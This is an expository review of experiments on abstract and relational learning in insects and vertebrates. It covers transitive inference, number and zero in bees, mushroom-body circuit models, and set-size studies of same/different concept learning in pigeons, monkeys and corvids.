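Paper wasps and honeybees perform differently in tests of transitive inference, working out an unknown relation from known ones. If Ann is taller than Beth and Beth is taller than Cara, for example, then Ann is taller than Cara. Experimenters train insects on five stimuli in four pairs, where A is better than B, B than C, C than D, and D than E. They then offer B and D together for the first time. A has always been the better choice and E the worse one, but B and D have each been better in one pair and worse in another. An animal that only remembers how often each stimulus was the better choice should therefore have no preference, while one that has put the five in order should choose B.

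Tibbetts, Agudelo and colleagues (2019), in *Transitive inference in Polistes paper wasps*, trained wasps of two species on neighbouring pairs from a ranked series, A to E, using shocks to mark the lower-ranked member of each pair. When then given B and D, which they had not seen together, the wasps chose B more often. Honeybees had failed an earlier version of the test that used black-and-white patterns in a Y-maze. They preferred A to E but showed no preference between B and D.

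Wasps have about as many neurons as bees, roughly a million, according to *Paper wasps capable of behavior that resembles logical reasoning* (2019). This counts against the suggestion that the bees failed because their nervous system is too small. Tibbetts suspected that social life made the difference, since paper wasps have a kind of complex social behaviour that honeybee colonies lack. Paper wasps live among ranked rivals, so the ability to put things in order is useful to them. This explanation is plausible, but the two groups of insects differ in too many ways for one comparison to establish it.

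Giurfa, Lee and Macri (2025), in *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength after training*, question whether the wasps needed to infer anything. When an animal can move freely during training, its own choices determine how often it experiences each outcome. Suppose it gets ten trials with each pair. It soon learns that A is always good, so it chooses B over A only once and gets one bad result from B. C and D are harder to tell apart because both have been good and bad, and the animal wrongly chooses D four times. If it also correctly chooses B over C seven times and D over E nine times, then B has been good 7 of the 8 times it was chosen, and D 9 of 13. The animal will prefer B to D because B has the better record, without having ranked the options.

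To control the outcomes, Giurfa and colleagues put 211 honeybees in harnesses and trained them with smells. A hungry bee extends its proboscis (its tubular mouthparts) when sugar water touches its antennae, and after training it also does so for a smell that predicts sugar. For the better smell in each pair, the sugar came just after the smell began. For the worse one, the sugar came first, which teaches a bee that the smell does not predict food. Every bee had 48 trials, in one of five orders. The bees then responded most to the smell that had always predicted sugar and least to the one that never had, but they responded about equally to B and D in all five groups. In three groups, the response to C depended on whether it had been the better or the worse smell in the last pair. Recent experience seems to have influenced the bees more than any ranking did, and Giurfa and colleagues suggest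 that the limits of bee memory may explain this.

The experiment makes it more likely that honeybees cannot solve the problem, or at least do not solve it readily. One weakness is that the bees smelled B and D separately and never had to choose between them. The experiment also does not explain why the wasps succeeded. If free movement creates a misleading preference for B, the free-flying bees should have shown it too, but they had no preference. The wasps saw colours and avoided shocks, while the free-flying bees saw patterns and looked for sugar. A fair comparison would give both insects the same stimuli and consequences.

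### Number and zero

Number is another kind of relational concept, because three stars and three lemons have only their number in common. In *Number-Based Visual Generalisation in the Honeybee*, bees saw a sample with two or three items and then had to choose the display with the same number. They could do this with items that were new to them, and even when they had to match three blue dots to three yellow lemons. *Numerical Cognition in Bees and Other Insects* reports an accuracy of around 80 per cent for matching the dots to the lemons. The bees performed at chance when they had to match a sample of four items to another display of four.

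The limit of about four also appears when bees meet items one after another. In the 1990s, Chittka and Geiger found that some honeybees look for food after passing a certain number of landmarks. According to *Counting insects*, several teams have replicated the result. In a field study that tracked bees by radar, most relied on the distance they had flown, but a clear minority searched near the landmark with the same number in the sequence as the one where they had previously found food. In a laboratory version, bees could use up to four landmarks.

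In 2018, Howard and colleagues claimed that honeybees understand zero. They trained some bees to choose the display with fewer shapes and others to choose the one with more. The bees then treated a blank display as having fewer shapes than any other, although no blank had appeared in their training. Howard and colleagues later reported that bees can learn to add and subtract.

The trouble is that displays with more shapes usually have more of other things too. Suppose a designer keeps the total black area $A$ constant and divides it into $n$ equal squares. Each square then has sides of length $\sqrt{A/n}$, and the total length of all the edges is

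$$L = 4n\sqrt{\frac{A}{n}} = 4\sqrt{nA}$$

If the squares in a display have a total area of 36 square centimetres, one square has 24 centimetres of edge and four equal squares have 48. A bee that preferred less edge would therefore always choose the display with fewer squares. It would also prefer a blank display, which has no edge, without having any concept of zero.

In *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks* (2021), MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues tested this with the stimuli from the zero experiment. Area was constant in those stimuli, but number correlated strongly with edge length (0.93) and spatial frequency (how often a display alternates between light and dark), and less strongly with the size of the smallest outline enclosing all the shapes. They trained ten bees to choose more shapes and ten to choose fewer. With new shapes, the bees chose correctly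 71 per cent of the time.

Two further tests separated number from the other cues. In the first, every display had two shapes, but some had more edge, a higher spatial frequency and a larger outline. The bees followed those cues in about two-thirds of their choices. In the second, displays of two shapes had more of all three cues than displays of three shapes. Bees trained to choose more mostly chose two shapes, and bees trained to choose fewer mostly chose three, following the visual cues rather than number 63 per cent of the time. MaBouDi and colleagues also built a nine-neuron model with no representation of number that reproduced the main results on zero.

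These tests are strong evidence against the claim about zero, because they used the same stimuli and gave the bees a direct choice between number and the alternatives. MaBouDi and colleagues acknowledge that the tests do not show that bees have no sense of number. The earlier matching experiments had included controls for edge length and total area, and the bees did just as well in them. But MaBouDi and colleagues argue that testing one cue at a time is not enough, since an animal may learn several cues and switch to another when one becomes useless. They had tried to address this in a separate experiment, in which bumblebees saw ten displays at once that varied in number and in several visual cues. The bumblebees did not appear to use any of the visual cues, but they could have judged each display by how long it took to inspect all its shapes.

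Shaki and Fischer had earlier criticised Howard and colleagues' work because they thought that the tests were not demanding enough and that the training may have biased the results. *Quantitative abilities of invertebrates* summarises the reply, in which Howard and colleagues pointed to their thousands of different patterns and to controls for cues such as total area, density and the space the shapes occupied. This does not answer MaBouDi and colleagues' tests, in which bees ignored number in favour of other cues. The summary's examples of controls also do not include edge length or spatial frequency, the two cues that varied most closely with number.

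*An insect brain organizes numbers on a left-to-right mental number line* describes an experiment that its researchers consider immune to such criticism. After training with one number, each bee saw two identical displays of a new number, one on the left and one on the right. The side it preferred depended on the number it had learned, as though small numbers belonged on the left and large ones on the right. Because the two displays were identical, no visual cue in them can explain the preference. But the bee must still have judged whether the new display had more or less of something than the old one, and using identical displays cannot by itself show whether the bee compared number or edge length. MaBouDi and colleagues think that transfer between the senses would be more convincing. Monkeys have shown such transfer by adding up a mixed sequence of shapes and tones and matching the total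 to a display with the same number of squares.

### How narrow the tests are

The positive results come from a small set of rules and stimuli. The main 2001 transfer experiment used two colours and two gratings. The wasps trained with eight colours or eight faces, and their smell test used three chemicals. Most of the rules have two values, such as same or different, and the experimenter rewards or punishes one of them throughout training. Honeybees have learned to choose the larger or the smaller of two figures and applied that rule to new shapes and colours, but only when the colours stimulated their green-sensitive receptors enough. A rule that fails with some colours is less general than a person's idea of "larger", although the failure may come from the bee's vision rather than its grasp of the relation.

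None of these experiments shows an insect reasoning by analogy. Weise and colleagues argue that their wasps did, because a new pair had to have the same relation as the training pairs. But each wasp learned one relation and could judge each new pair separately. A harder test would show the animal a sample pair, whose two items are sometimes the same and sometimes different, and ask it to choose another pair with the same relation. The experiments also don't show insects combining old rules into a new one. The bees that used two rules in the 2012 experiment had already received sugar for displays that fitted both.

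Researchers have tested very few insect species, and those species live in similar ways. Honeybees and paper wasps are both social insects that fly out to forage and return to a nest. Giurfa suspects that judging sameness and difference helps bees find their way through a changing landscape. The honeybees were also experienced foragers whose earlier lives nobody had observed. In some of these tasks they chose at random at the start of training, so they did not already know the answer, but they may have had relevant knowledge. The experiments on sameness also did not vary the number of training items to see how transfer changed, so they provide no set-size function to compare with those of other animals.

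## How can fewer than a million neurons do this?

Most of what biologists know about the circuits behind insect learning comes from studies of smell, because a bee in a harness can learn a smell while researchers record from its brain or inject drugs into it. The smell circuit is also small enough to trace from end to end.

### From the antenna to a choice

*Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* (Parnas, Manoim and Lin, 2024) describes the fruit fly's version. Most smell-sensitive neurons carry a single type of receptor, and those with the same receptor send their signals to the same one of 51 small clusters of connections near the front of the brain. From there, *projection neurons* carry the signals to the mushroom body and pass them to many more *Kenyon cells*. The Kenyon cells connect to a small number of output neurons, some of which push the fly towards a smell and others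 away from it.

On each side of the fly's brain, about 150 projection neurons send signals to about 2,500 Kenyon cells, according to *Induction of aversive learning through thermogenetic activation of Kenyon cell ensembles*. For the honeybee, *A Simple Computational Model of the Bee Mushroom Body* (Peng and Chittka, 2017) gives figures of 800 to 900 projection neurons, 170,000 Kenyon cells and about 400 output neurons. Kenyon cells therefore outnumber projection neurons by about 17 to 1 in the fly and about 200 to 1 in the bee. The comparison is rough because the bee's mushroom bodies also process sight, taste and touch.

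Learning changes the connections between Kenyon cells and output neurons. When a fly smells something and then gets sugar, certain neurons release dopamine onto the connections that lead to the "avoid" output neurons. The dopamine weakens those connections, so the smell now activates the "avoid" neurons less strongly and the fly approaches it. An electric shock activates other dopamine neurons, which weaken the connections to the "approach" neurons. The dopamine reaches every Kenyon cell in that part of the mushroom body, but it weakens only the connections of cells that the smell has just activated, which ties the memory to that smell.

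In bees, activating a single neuron can replace a sugar reward during learning. Giurfa (2025), in *Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains*, describes a 1993 experiment in which Hammer artificially activated a neuron called VUMmx1 instead of giving bees sugar. The bees learned a smell if the activation came just after it, but not if it came before. The same is true when they learn with real sugar. VUMmx1 belongs to a class of neurons that contain octopamine, a chemical relative of adrenaline. Hammer and Menzel later injected octopamine directly into the mushroom bodies while the bees smelled something, and this also replaced the sugar.

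### How far a learned response spreads

In one set of fly experiments that Parnas and colleagues cite, the average smell activated 59 per cent of the projection neurons but only 6 per cent of the Kenyon cells. Suppose two unrelated smells each activate cells at random in these proportions. Of the projection neurons that respond to the first smell, 59 per cent will also respond to the second, so a fly that learned directly from projection neurons would apply more than half of what it learned about one smell to any other. Among the Kenyon cells, the overlap is only 6 per cent. Biologists use the term *sparse coding* when only a small share of cells respond to each smell. Few Kenyon cells respond because each one receives a mostly random set of inputs and fires only when several are active at once, and because an inhibitory neuron reduces the activity of all the Kenyon cells.

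Overlap between Kenyon cells can then produce a generalisation gradient, just as overlap between receptors can. If a trained smell activates 100 Kenyon cells and a new smell activates 60 of them, the new smell should produce roughly 60 per cent of the learned response, provided all the connections count equally. In *Flexible specificity of memory in Drosophila depends on a comparison between choices*, two chemically similar smells activated many of the same Kenyon cells, while a dissimilar smell produced a very different response. When researchers remove the inhibition, more Kenyon cells respond to each smell, and flies become worse at learning to tell similar smells apart.

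The sparsest code would give each smell its own Kenyon cell. The fly could then never confuse two smells, but it would also fail to generalise between them, and it would miss a smell whenever that one cell failed to fire. Using a small group of cells for each smell is a compromise between telling smells apart and generalising between them.

Overlap only partly determines the width of the gradient, because a fly can treat the same two smells as alike or different depending on the choice it faces. Parnas and colleagues describe flies that were punished with one smell but not with a similar one. The flies preferred the unpunished smell when the alternative was the punished one, but when the alternative was an unrelated smell, they avoided the unpunished smell as though it were the punished one. A bee and a pigeon could therefore appear to have different gradients just because the experimenters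 offered them different choices.

To test how much behaviour such a circuit can produce, Peng and Chittka built a model with realistic proportions of cells and random wiring. They did not adjust its parameters to match any particular experiment. The model still produced peak shift, but only if both the connections from projection neurons to Kenyon cells and those from Kenyon cells to output neurons could change. With more inputs to each Kenyon cell, it showed peak shift more often but became worse at telling a mixture of two smells from its parts.

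Generalising between visual patterns may take even less. In *Insect Bio-inspired Neural Network Provides New Evidence on How Simple Feature Detectors*, Roper, Fernando and Chittka (2017) compared honeybees with networks that had just eight edge-orientation detectors. They argue that such simple parts can be enough for complex visual generalisation.

### When adding up is not enough

Some problems are impossible for an animal that only adds up what it has learned about each part. In *negative patterning*, smell A brings sugar and smell B brings sugar, but the two together bring nothing. Let $w_A$ and $w_B$ be the strengths of the two learned associations, and suppose the bee extends its proboscis when the total exceeds a threshold $\theta$. To solve the problem it needs

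$$w_A > \theta, \qquad w_B > \theta, \qquad w_A + w_B < \theta$$

The threshold is above zero, because the bee does not respond to plain air. The first two conditions then make the sum of the two strengths greater than $2\theta$, which contradicts the third. So no pair of strengths will work, however long the training lasts.

A cell that responds only to the mixture solves the problem. If A and B each contribute 1, the mixture cell contributes −2 and the threshold is 0.5, then each smell alone gives 1, which is above the threshold, and the mixture gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, which is below it. A Kenyon cell that receives some of its inputs from neurons tuned to A and others from neurons tuned to B may respond this way, staying silent for either smell alone but firing when the two are mixed. Peng and Chittka's model learned negative patterning in this way, and did worse when they let more of its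 Kenyon cells respond to each smell.

Bees seem to treat a mixture much as this solution suggests. According to Giurfa, experiments designed to distinguish two theories of how animals learn mixtures favoured the one in which they perceive the parts plus an extra cue that belongs only to the combination. In the other theory, animals learn the mixture as a single new thing, unrelated to its parts.

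Devaud, Papouin and colleagues (2015), in *Neural substrate for higher-order learning in an insect*, tested whether bees need their mushroom bodies for such problems. They injected the mushroom bodies of some bees with procaine, an anaesthetic, and those of others with salt solution. The bees that received salt solution learned negative patterning, and those that received procaine did not. The procaine bees could still smell and learn, because they did as well as the others when A and B each brought sugar and a mixture of two other smells, C and D, did not. In that task each smell always has the same outcome, so bees can solve it by adding up what they have learned about each smell.

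In another experiment, Devaud and colleagues injected picrotoxin, which blocks the inhibitory signal GABA. The bees failed at patterning when the drug went into the input region of the mushroom bodies, but not the output region. This suggests that the bees need the inhibition that keeps the Kenyon cells' responses sparse, as the model would predict.

The mushroom bodies may help whenever there is a lot to learn, not only when adding up fails. Komischke (2005) studied bees that had lost part of the mushroom bodies' input region on one side of the brain. They were slower to learn a problem with four smells, two rewarded and two not, even though every smell had a consistent outcome. Bees can learn simple problems without the mushroom bodies because VUMmx1 also reaches the antennal lobes, the first brain regions to process smells, and octopamine injected there can also replace a sugar reward.

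Bees also need their mushroom bodies for a problem that a simpler circuit can solve. In positive patterning, neither smell brings sugar alone but the mixture does, so an animal could succeed by adding two weak associations that are strong enough to trigger a response only when combined. *Olfactory learning without the mushroom bodies* describes a model that did this with no mushroom bodies. Devaud and colleagues' bees failed the same problem when their mushroom bodies were anaesthetised. A model can evidently match an animal's behaviour without working the same way.

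Fruit flies, with less than a quarter of the honeybee's neurons, can learn negative patterning too, as Durrieu, Wystrach and colleagues (2020) found in *Fruit flies can learn non-elemental olfactory discriminations*.

### A circuit for "same" and "different"

Cells that respond to combinations could help a bee learn to choose blue after blue and yellow after yellow. But they would not help when the experimenter switched to striped patterns, because the bee has learned nothing about combinations of stripes. To pass this transfer test, the bee needs a signal that it has just seen an item, whatever the item is.

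In *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network*, Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues (2018) found a possible source of this signal in recordings from bees. When a bee meets a smell again, its Kenyon cells respond less, by up to half, even if the smell brought neither reward nor punishment. Cope and colleagues' model therefore multiplies a Kenyon cell's activity by 0.7 when a stimulus is repeated. It also includes a few inhibitory neurons that add up the activity of all the Kenyon cells and fire only if the total is high.

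Suppose, using invented numbers, that any stimulus produces 100 units of Kenyon cell activity at first and 60 when it is repeated, and that an inhibitory neuron fires only above 80. A bee passes a blue disc at the entrance to the maze. In the arms, blue now produces 60 units and the neuron does not fire, while yellow produces 100 and it does. If the bee passes a vertical grating at the entrance instead, the vertical grating in the arms produces 60 and the horizontal one 100. The neuron's activity depends only on total Kenyon cell activity, so anything the bee learns about the neuron's activity will apply to colours, gratings and smells.

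The bee still has to learn whether the neuron's firing is a good sign or a bad one. In the model, the inhibitory neurons connect to output neurons that make the bee enter an arm, and when both are active the strength $w$ of the connection changes by

$$\Delta w = -0.03\left(R - \tfrac{2}{3}\right)$$

where $R$ is 1 if the bee finds sugar and 0 if it doesn't. In the matching task, a bee that enters the arm with the new item finds nothing, so the inhibition grows by 0.02 and the bee becomes less likely to choose a new item again. In the opposite task the same choice brings sugar, and the inhibition shrinks by 0.01. Choosing the repeated item changes nothing here, because the inhibitory neurons are silent.

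Cope and colleagues ran 360 simulated bees, each with its own random wiring, through a version of the 2001 experiment. The simulated bees learned at about the speed of the real ones, which took 60 trials and reached about 75 per cent correct, and they transferred both rules to new stimuli. The transfer disappeared when the researchers prevented the inhibitory connections from changing, but not when they blocked only the ordinary learning between Kenyon cells and output neurons. An earlier model by Arena and colleagues had also transferred the rules, but it learned them in three trials and required Kenyon cells to respond more strongly to a repeated stimulus, the opposite of what the recordings show.

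Parts of the circuit have some independent support. Parnas and colleagues describe an output neuron in flies that responds to new smells but not familiar ones, and partially to a new smell that resembles a familiar one. When Cope and colleagues published their model, nobody had found a neuron like this in bees. They assumed that the inhibitory neurons have a high threshold, and adjusted it until the neurons responded only to new stimuli.

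The timing also fits poorly, because the weaker response to a repeated smell lasts several minutes, whereas bees in the matching task remember the sample for only about five seconds. Cope and colleagues present the short memory as something their model shares with bees, but a trace that lasts minutes should let a bee remember the sample for much longer. Responses to colours may recover faster than responses to smells, or some other part of the task may limit the bees' memory.

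Another weakness is that the model's stimuli were all about equally strong. In the invented example, a faint smell that produced 70 units at first would never make the inhibitory neuron fire, so the bee would treat it as "same" even when it was new. A vivid pattern that produced 140 units at first would still produce 84 when repeated, so the bee would treat the repeat as "different". In *Conceptualization of relative size by honeybees*, Avarguès-Weber, d’Amaro and colleagues (2014) tested the rule about larger and smaller figures with new colours, and found that real bees sometimes fail when a stimulus drives their receptors weakly. That failure probably began in the eye and involves another rule, so it does not support this model.

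### No concept, or a cheap one?

If bees do work like this, one could conclude that they have no concept of sameness. They would be responding to a drop in total activity, which happens to accompany sameness in the experimenter's maze. One could similarly conclude from the nine-neuron model that imitated bees' choices of "zero" that bees have no concept of number.

One could also conclude that sameness is easy to compute. Cope and colleagues lean towards this view, and question whether concept learning should count as a higher mental process when its mechanism may be little more complicated than simple association. Many species and brain areas respond less to repeated stimuli, so vertebrates might use the same mechanism. Giurfa is more cautious about calling the bee's solution simple, and argues in his review of sameness learning that structures with fewer neurons need not work on simpler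 principles.

Monkeys, at least, probably have something more than this circuit. Cope and colleagues note that capuchins' learning of sameness does not depend on the time between the sample and the choice, which a fading response cannot explain. They expect animals with larger brains to have additional mechanisms. But a monkey could have this circuit as well as a better one, and use whichever the task allows.

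An experiment could separate these possibilities by making the repeated item produce more total activity than the new one. After ordinary training on matching, the animal would see a blue sample and then choose between a much brighter blue and a very dim yellow. With the invented numbers, the repeated blue might produce 84 units and the new yellow 70. An animal that relied on total activity would choose the yellow, which has the lower total, while one that compared the items themselves would choose the blue. The experimenter would first have to check that the animal could see both colours well and did not already prefer dim ones.

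If bees chose yellow while pigeons and monkeys chose blue, the vertebrates would have a process that the bees lacked, or at least did not use, and the first reading would gain support. If all of them chose yellow, the simple mechanism would look widespread, and it would be odd to deny the concept only to the insects. If the bees chose blue, Cope and colleagues' model would be wrong about how bees match. Monkeys that usually chose blue but made more mistakes when the yellow was dim might be using both mechanisms.

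A drug experiment could test the bee circuit more directly. In the model, transfer depends on inhibition in the output region of the mushroom bodies. Injecting picrotoxin into that region left negative patterning intact. If the model is right, the same injection should stop bees from applying a matching rule to new items without stopping them from learning individual colours. The matching experiments used free-flying bees, which are hard to inject and test, but Giurfa describes virtual-reality arenas in which a tethered bee walks on a floating ball and learns to choose between projected objects.

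Waddell and Park (2025), in *Cognitive primitives of the insect brain*, propose a broader version of the idea that simple operations underlie impressive behaviour. They describe four "cognitive primitives", elementary processes that they expect to find in insects and humans alike. One is deliberation, which researchers can measure as the delay before a choice. Flies take longer to tell two concentrations of a smell apart when they are more similar, and the Kenyon cells involved are slower to fire. The other three are actively sampling the surroundings (which requires some working memory), learning without immediate reward or punishment, and generalisation. For generalisation, they cite flies that recognised a learned visual pattern after it had moved or its background had changed colour.

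Waddell and Park's proposal gives researchers something to measure in both flies and people, but similar measurements can have different causes. Almost any system that collects noisy evidence before acting, for example, should take longer on harder choices. For relational rules in bees, including "above" and "below", they rely on a 2013 review, five years older than the slow-motion films that showed most bees solving that task by inspecting only the lower item. They say only that the primitives "may be implemented by homologous circuit motifs". Whether insects and vertebrates inherited such circuits from a shared ancestor is a question for comparative anatomy and genetics.

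Waddell and Park suggest that complex human abilities may come from "the expansion and diversification of existing cognitive principles". They do not claim that a human brain is just a larger fly brain, and they give a part to new types of neuron, which let a brain carry out a wider range of computations.

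## How many examples do different vertebrates need to learn the same rule?

Honeybees that learned to match colours went on to match striped patterns. Pigeons often fail this kind of test, although their brains are much larger. In 1988 Anthony Wright and colleagues taught one group of pigeons a matching task with two pictures, an apple and a duck, and another group the same task with 152. According to Gjinaj, Dadda and Miletto Petrazzini (2025), in *Visual Discrimination Task in Guppies Using a Simultaneous Matching-to-Sample Procedure*, the first group learned in about 1,200 trials and the second in about 27,000. Only the second group could match pictures they had never seen.

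In the matching task, a sample picture appears in the middle, with the matching picture on one side and a different picture on the other, so $n$ pictures allow $2n(n-1)$ displays. Two pictures allow only four displays, and a pigeon can memorise which side to peck for each. With 152 pictures there are 45,904, and the matching rule becomes easier to learn than the displays. The first group's failure may therefore reflect its training more than any limit on what pigeons can learn. Wright, Jeffrey Katz and colleagues later tested this idea by giving several species nearly the same task and increasing the number of pictures step by step.

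### From 8 pictures to 1,024

Goodman (2011) describes the pigeon version of the task in *Same/Different Reversal Learning in Pigeons (Columba livia)*. A bird sees a picture and pecks it 20 times. A second picture then appears below the first, along with a white rectangle. If the two pictures are the same, the bird should peck the lower one. If they differ, it should peck the rectangle. A correct choice earns food. After a mistake, the bird waits 15 seconds and repeats the trial until it chooses correctly.

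Training starts with eight pictures, which make 8 matching pairs and 56 mismatched ones. Once a bird reaches the required accuracy, it has six test sessions, each with 90 familiar trials and 10 trials with new pictures. The birds get food for correct answers to the new pictures too, but they see each one only once, so they can't learn the answer from the test. The researchers then repeatedly double the set, up to 1,024 pictures, with a new test after every expansion except the first. Since $n$ pictures make $n^2$ pairs, 128 pictures make 16,384 and 1,024 make more than a million.

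Wright and Kelly (2017) summarise the results in *Comparative approaches to same/different abstract-concept learning*. Pigeons, rhesus monkeys and capuchin monkeys all took 3,000 to 4,000 trials to learn the first eight pictures, and all then performed at chance with new ones. They improved as the training set grew. The monkeys were as accurate with new pictures as with familiar ones after training with 128 pictures, and the pigeons after training with 256. Accuracy at that point was 80 to 85 per cent. The researchers call this full concept learning, but the term describes only how accurate the animals were, not how they did it.

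Practice alone did not produce the improvement. Katz and Wright kept some pigeons on the original eight pictures and tested them at the same points in training as the others, and these birds never transferred the rule. One rhesus monkey in a similar control did better on its second and third tests but fell back to chance on the fourth. Resemblance to the training pictures does not explain the improvement well either, because the animals did about as well with new pictures that people judged unlike the old ones. This assumes that pigeons and people find the same pictures alike.

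Debbie Kelly, Wright and colleagues then tested Clark's nutcrackers, members of the crow family that hide thousands of pine seeds and recover them months later. They expected these birds to have an advantage, since finding the seeds means remembering how food, place and time go together. The nutcrackers reached full transfer after training with 128 pictures, and scored 66 per cent with new pictures after training with only eight. *Corvids Outperform Pigeons and Primates in Learning a Basic Concept* (2017) reports almost the same performance from black-billed magpies, which store much less food, so this performance does not require as much practice with hidden food as nutcrackers get.

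| Species | Accuracy with new pictures after training with 8 | Pictures at full transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Clark's nutcracker | 66% | 128 |
| Black-billed magpie | Above chance | 128 |
| Rhesus and capuchin monkeys | 50% (chance) | 128 |
| Pigeon | 50% (chance) | 256 |

Wright and Kelly attribute these two species' skill with relations to how their brains evolved. Corvids have many neurons for the size of their brains, but the nutcrackers came from the wild, so their earlier experience may also have helped.

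A score of 66 per cent is hard to interpret. If a bird scores 82 per cent when it uses the rule and 50 per cent when it guesses, it would average 66 by using the rule on half of the trials. A group would also average 66 if half of the birds had learned the rule and the rest had not, or if all of them relied on a weak resemblance between new and old pictures. In *Issues in the Comparative Cognition of Abstract-Concept Learning*, Katz, Wright and Bodily therefore want equal accuracy on new and familiar items before crediting a species with a concept. Many of the insect experiments would probably not meet that standard.

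### What the set-size function shows

In *Concept learning set-size functions for Clark's nutcrackers* (2016), the birds' accuracy with new pictures rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of training pictures. Each doubling of the set therefore added about the same number of percentage points:

$$T = a + b \log_2 n$$

Here $T$ is the percentage correct with new pictures, $n$ is the number of training pictures, $b$ is the gain in $T$ from each doubling of $n$, and $a$ sets the height of the line.

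We can roughly estimate $a$ and $b$ from the nutcrackers, which scored 66 per cent with eight pictures. Suppose they scored 82 per cent with 128, which is typical of the other species at full transfer. That is a gain of 16 points over four doublings, or 4 points per doubling, so $b = 4$ and $a = 66 - 3 \times 4 = 54$. These values come from two points, one of them assumed, and are not a proper fit to the data.

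Now take a second species with the same slope but $a = 46$. It would always be 8 points behind, and it would need two extra doublings to catch up. That means 128 pictures instead of 32 to reach 74 per cent, and 512 instead of 128 to reach 82. In general, the second species needs

$$2^{(54-46)/4} = 4$$

times as many pictures for any given accuracy. Both species would gain equally from each doubling, but one would start further back, perhaps because it sees the pictures less clearly. This would be about as clean a difference of degree as the experiment could produce.

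The real curves differ in slope and shape. Monkeys started at 50 per cent and reached full transfer at the same set size as the nutcrackers, so on the same rough assumption they gained 8 points per doubling, twice as much as the nutcrackers. Pigeons gained more slowly than monkeys. Goodman reports that pigeons showed no transfer with 8 or 32 pictures and partial transfer with 64 and 128, so their improvement seems to have started late rather than followed a straight line. Still, accuracy with new pictures rose in every species until it equalled accuracy with familiar ones, which suggests that the species differ in degree.

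The set size at full transfer also depends on how accurate the animals are with familiar pictures. On the nutcracker line, a bird that scores 82 per cent with familiar pictures reaches full transfer at a set size of 128. If it scored 90 per cent, it would need 512, even if it did just as well with new pictures. This matters for the monkeys, because their accuracy with familiar pictures rose as the set grew. So 128 and 256 don't quite measure how fast each species learns the rule.

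### The cost of starting small

The pigeons' disadvantage may result largely from starting with eight pictures. *Concept Learning Carryover Effects From the Initial Training Set in Pigeons* describes birds that started with 32, 64 or 1,024 instead. Those that started with 32 learned the task as quickly as earlier birds had with eight, and they did better with new pictures than the earlier birds did after their training set had grown to 32. The groups that started with 64 and 1,024 learned only somewhat more slowly, and were as accurate with new pictures as with familiar ones. So pigeons can reach full transfer with 64 pictures, a quarter of the number in the original experiment.

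With 32 and 64 pictures, these pigeons transferred as well as monkeys had at the same set sizes. But the monkeys had started with eight pictures before moving to larger sets, and starting with so few may have limited their transfer too. A fair comparison would start both species with 64.

The usual explanation for why starting with only a few pictures does lasting harm is that the animals memorise individual displays and then stick to the habit. Wright Lab's *Learning*, a web page about the research, suggests instead that the birds do learn the relation but apply it only to the pictures they know. A pigeon might correctly judge whether two of its eight familiar pictures are the same, without applying that judgment to pictures in general.

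Older evidence suggests that pigeons notice sameness even with very few items. *Pigeons Have Much Cognitive Behavior in Common With Humans* (Zentall, 2021) describes an experiment with only four colours, in which some pigeons learned to choose whichever of two colours differed from a sample. The experimenters then replaced one of the two options with another familiar colour that the bird had never seen with that sample. Replacing the correct colour made little difference, but replacing the incorrect colour, which matched the sample, lowered accuracy sharply. The birds seem to have been finding the match and avoiding it. If they had just memorised which colour to choose after each sample, replacing the correct colour should have lowered their accuracy more.

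### How three pictures can be enough

Pigeons can learn to match with far fewer than 64 pictures if they attend closely enough to the sample. In 1997 Wright trained pigeons with pictures of an apple, a duck and a bunch of grapes, which can be arranged into 12 displays. He trained each bird on six of these, then tested it on the other six and on new pictures. Birds that pecked the sample once, or not at all, failed even on the other six displays, although they knew all the pictures in them. They had apparently memorised each training display as a whole. Birds that had to peck the sample 20 times before the options appeared were as accurate with new pictures as with the training ones.

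Colombo and Scarf discuss the reason in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* When all three pictures appear together, the pigeon has no cue that the middle one is the sample. If it has to peck the sample twenty times before the options appear, it is more likely to compare them with the sample. A bee in a Y-shaped maze also passes the sample before it reaches the options, which may partly explain why bees could transfer the rule after training with two colours.

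The number of training stimuli also mattered. When Colombo and colleagues used 20 pecks but only two training stimuli, their pigeons failed to transfer the rule. With a third stimulus, the pigeons succeeded, and their results closely resembled those of monkeys in an earlier experiment. Both species transferred the rule when one of the new stimuli was a colour and the other a shape, but failed when both were shapes. A shared failure like this is more informative than a shared success, because researchers can more easily produce a success by adjusting the training until the animals pass.

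However, pigeons that began the same/different task with eight pictures did not learn the rule, even though they also pecked the first picture 20 times. The same/different task is harder than matching because the bird has to decide whether a single pair is alike enough. In matching, one option is always the same as the sample, so the bird can compare the two options and choose the better one. The species in the main comparison also differed in how many times they had to touch the first picture. Rhesus monkeys touched it 10 times, and capuchins did not have to touch it at all.

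### Finding the odd one out

In an oddity task, the animal has to choose the item that differs from the others. Zentall describes pigeons that faced three lit keys, two of one colour and one of another. They improved from 33 per cent correct, which is chance, to about 50 per cent and then more or less stopped improving. They did this by favouring one colour. A bird that always pecks red is right whenever red is the odd colour, which is half the time.

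Adding more matching items made the task much easier. Pigeons learned quickly with five items, and very quickly with 25, of which 24 were the same. If the birds had to learn about each position separately, 25 positions should have been harder than three. The odd item presumably stood out from a uniform background, as a single red dot among green ones does for a person.

Large displays create a problem for anyone who wants to study sameness, because an animal can judge how varied the whole display looks. Young and Wasserman trained pigeons to distinguish displays of 16 identical pictures from displays of 16 different ones. A standard measure of variety is entropy,

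$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the display taken up by picture $i$. Sixteen different pictures have an entropy of 4, and 16 identical ones have an entropy of 0. Two different pictures have an entropy of only 1, so a bird that judges variety may well treat them as "same". In later experiments with two pictures, pigeons either performed at chance or responded "same".

Katz and Wright used pairs for this reason. A pair gives only a weak signal of variety, but a bird with a low enough threshold for variety could still pass, as the paper wasps may have done.

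### Learning how problems work

The study of learning sets began with Harry Harlow's experiments on monkeys, published in 1949. He let the monkeys choose several times between two objects, one of which always had food under it, then started again with two new objects. The first choice with each new pair was a guess. According to Zentall, the monkeys' second choice was correct about 65 per cent of the time on early problems and about 98 per cent of the time after long practice.

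By then the monkeys seemed to follow a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift: if the first object they chose had food, they chose it again, and if it didn't, they chose the other. *Structure learning in action* distinguishes two things the monkeys had to learn. They had to find out which object had the food in each problem, because that changed, but they needed to learn only once that one object had food and the other didn't, because that was true of every problem.

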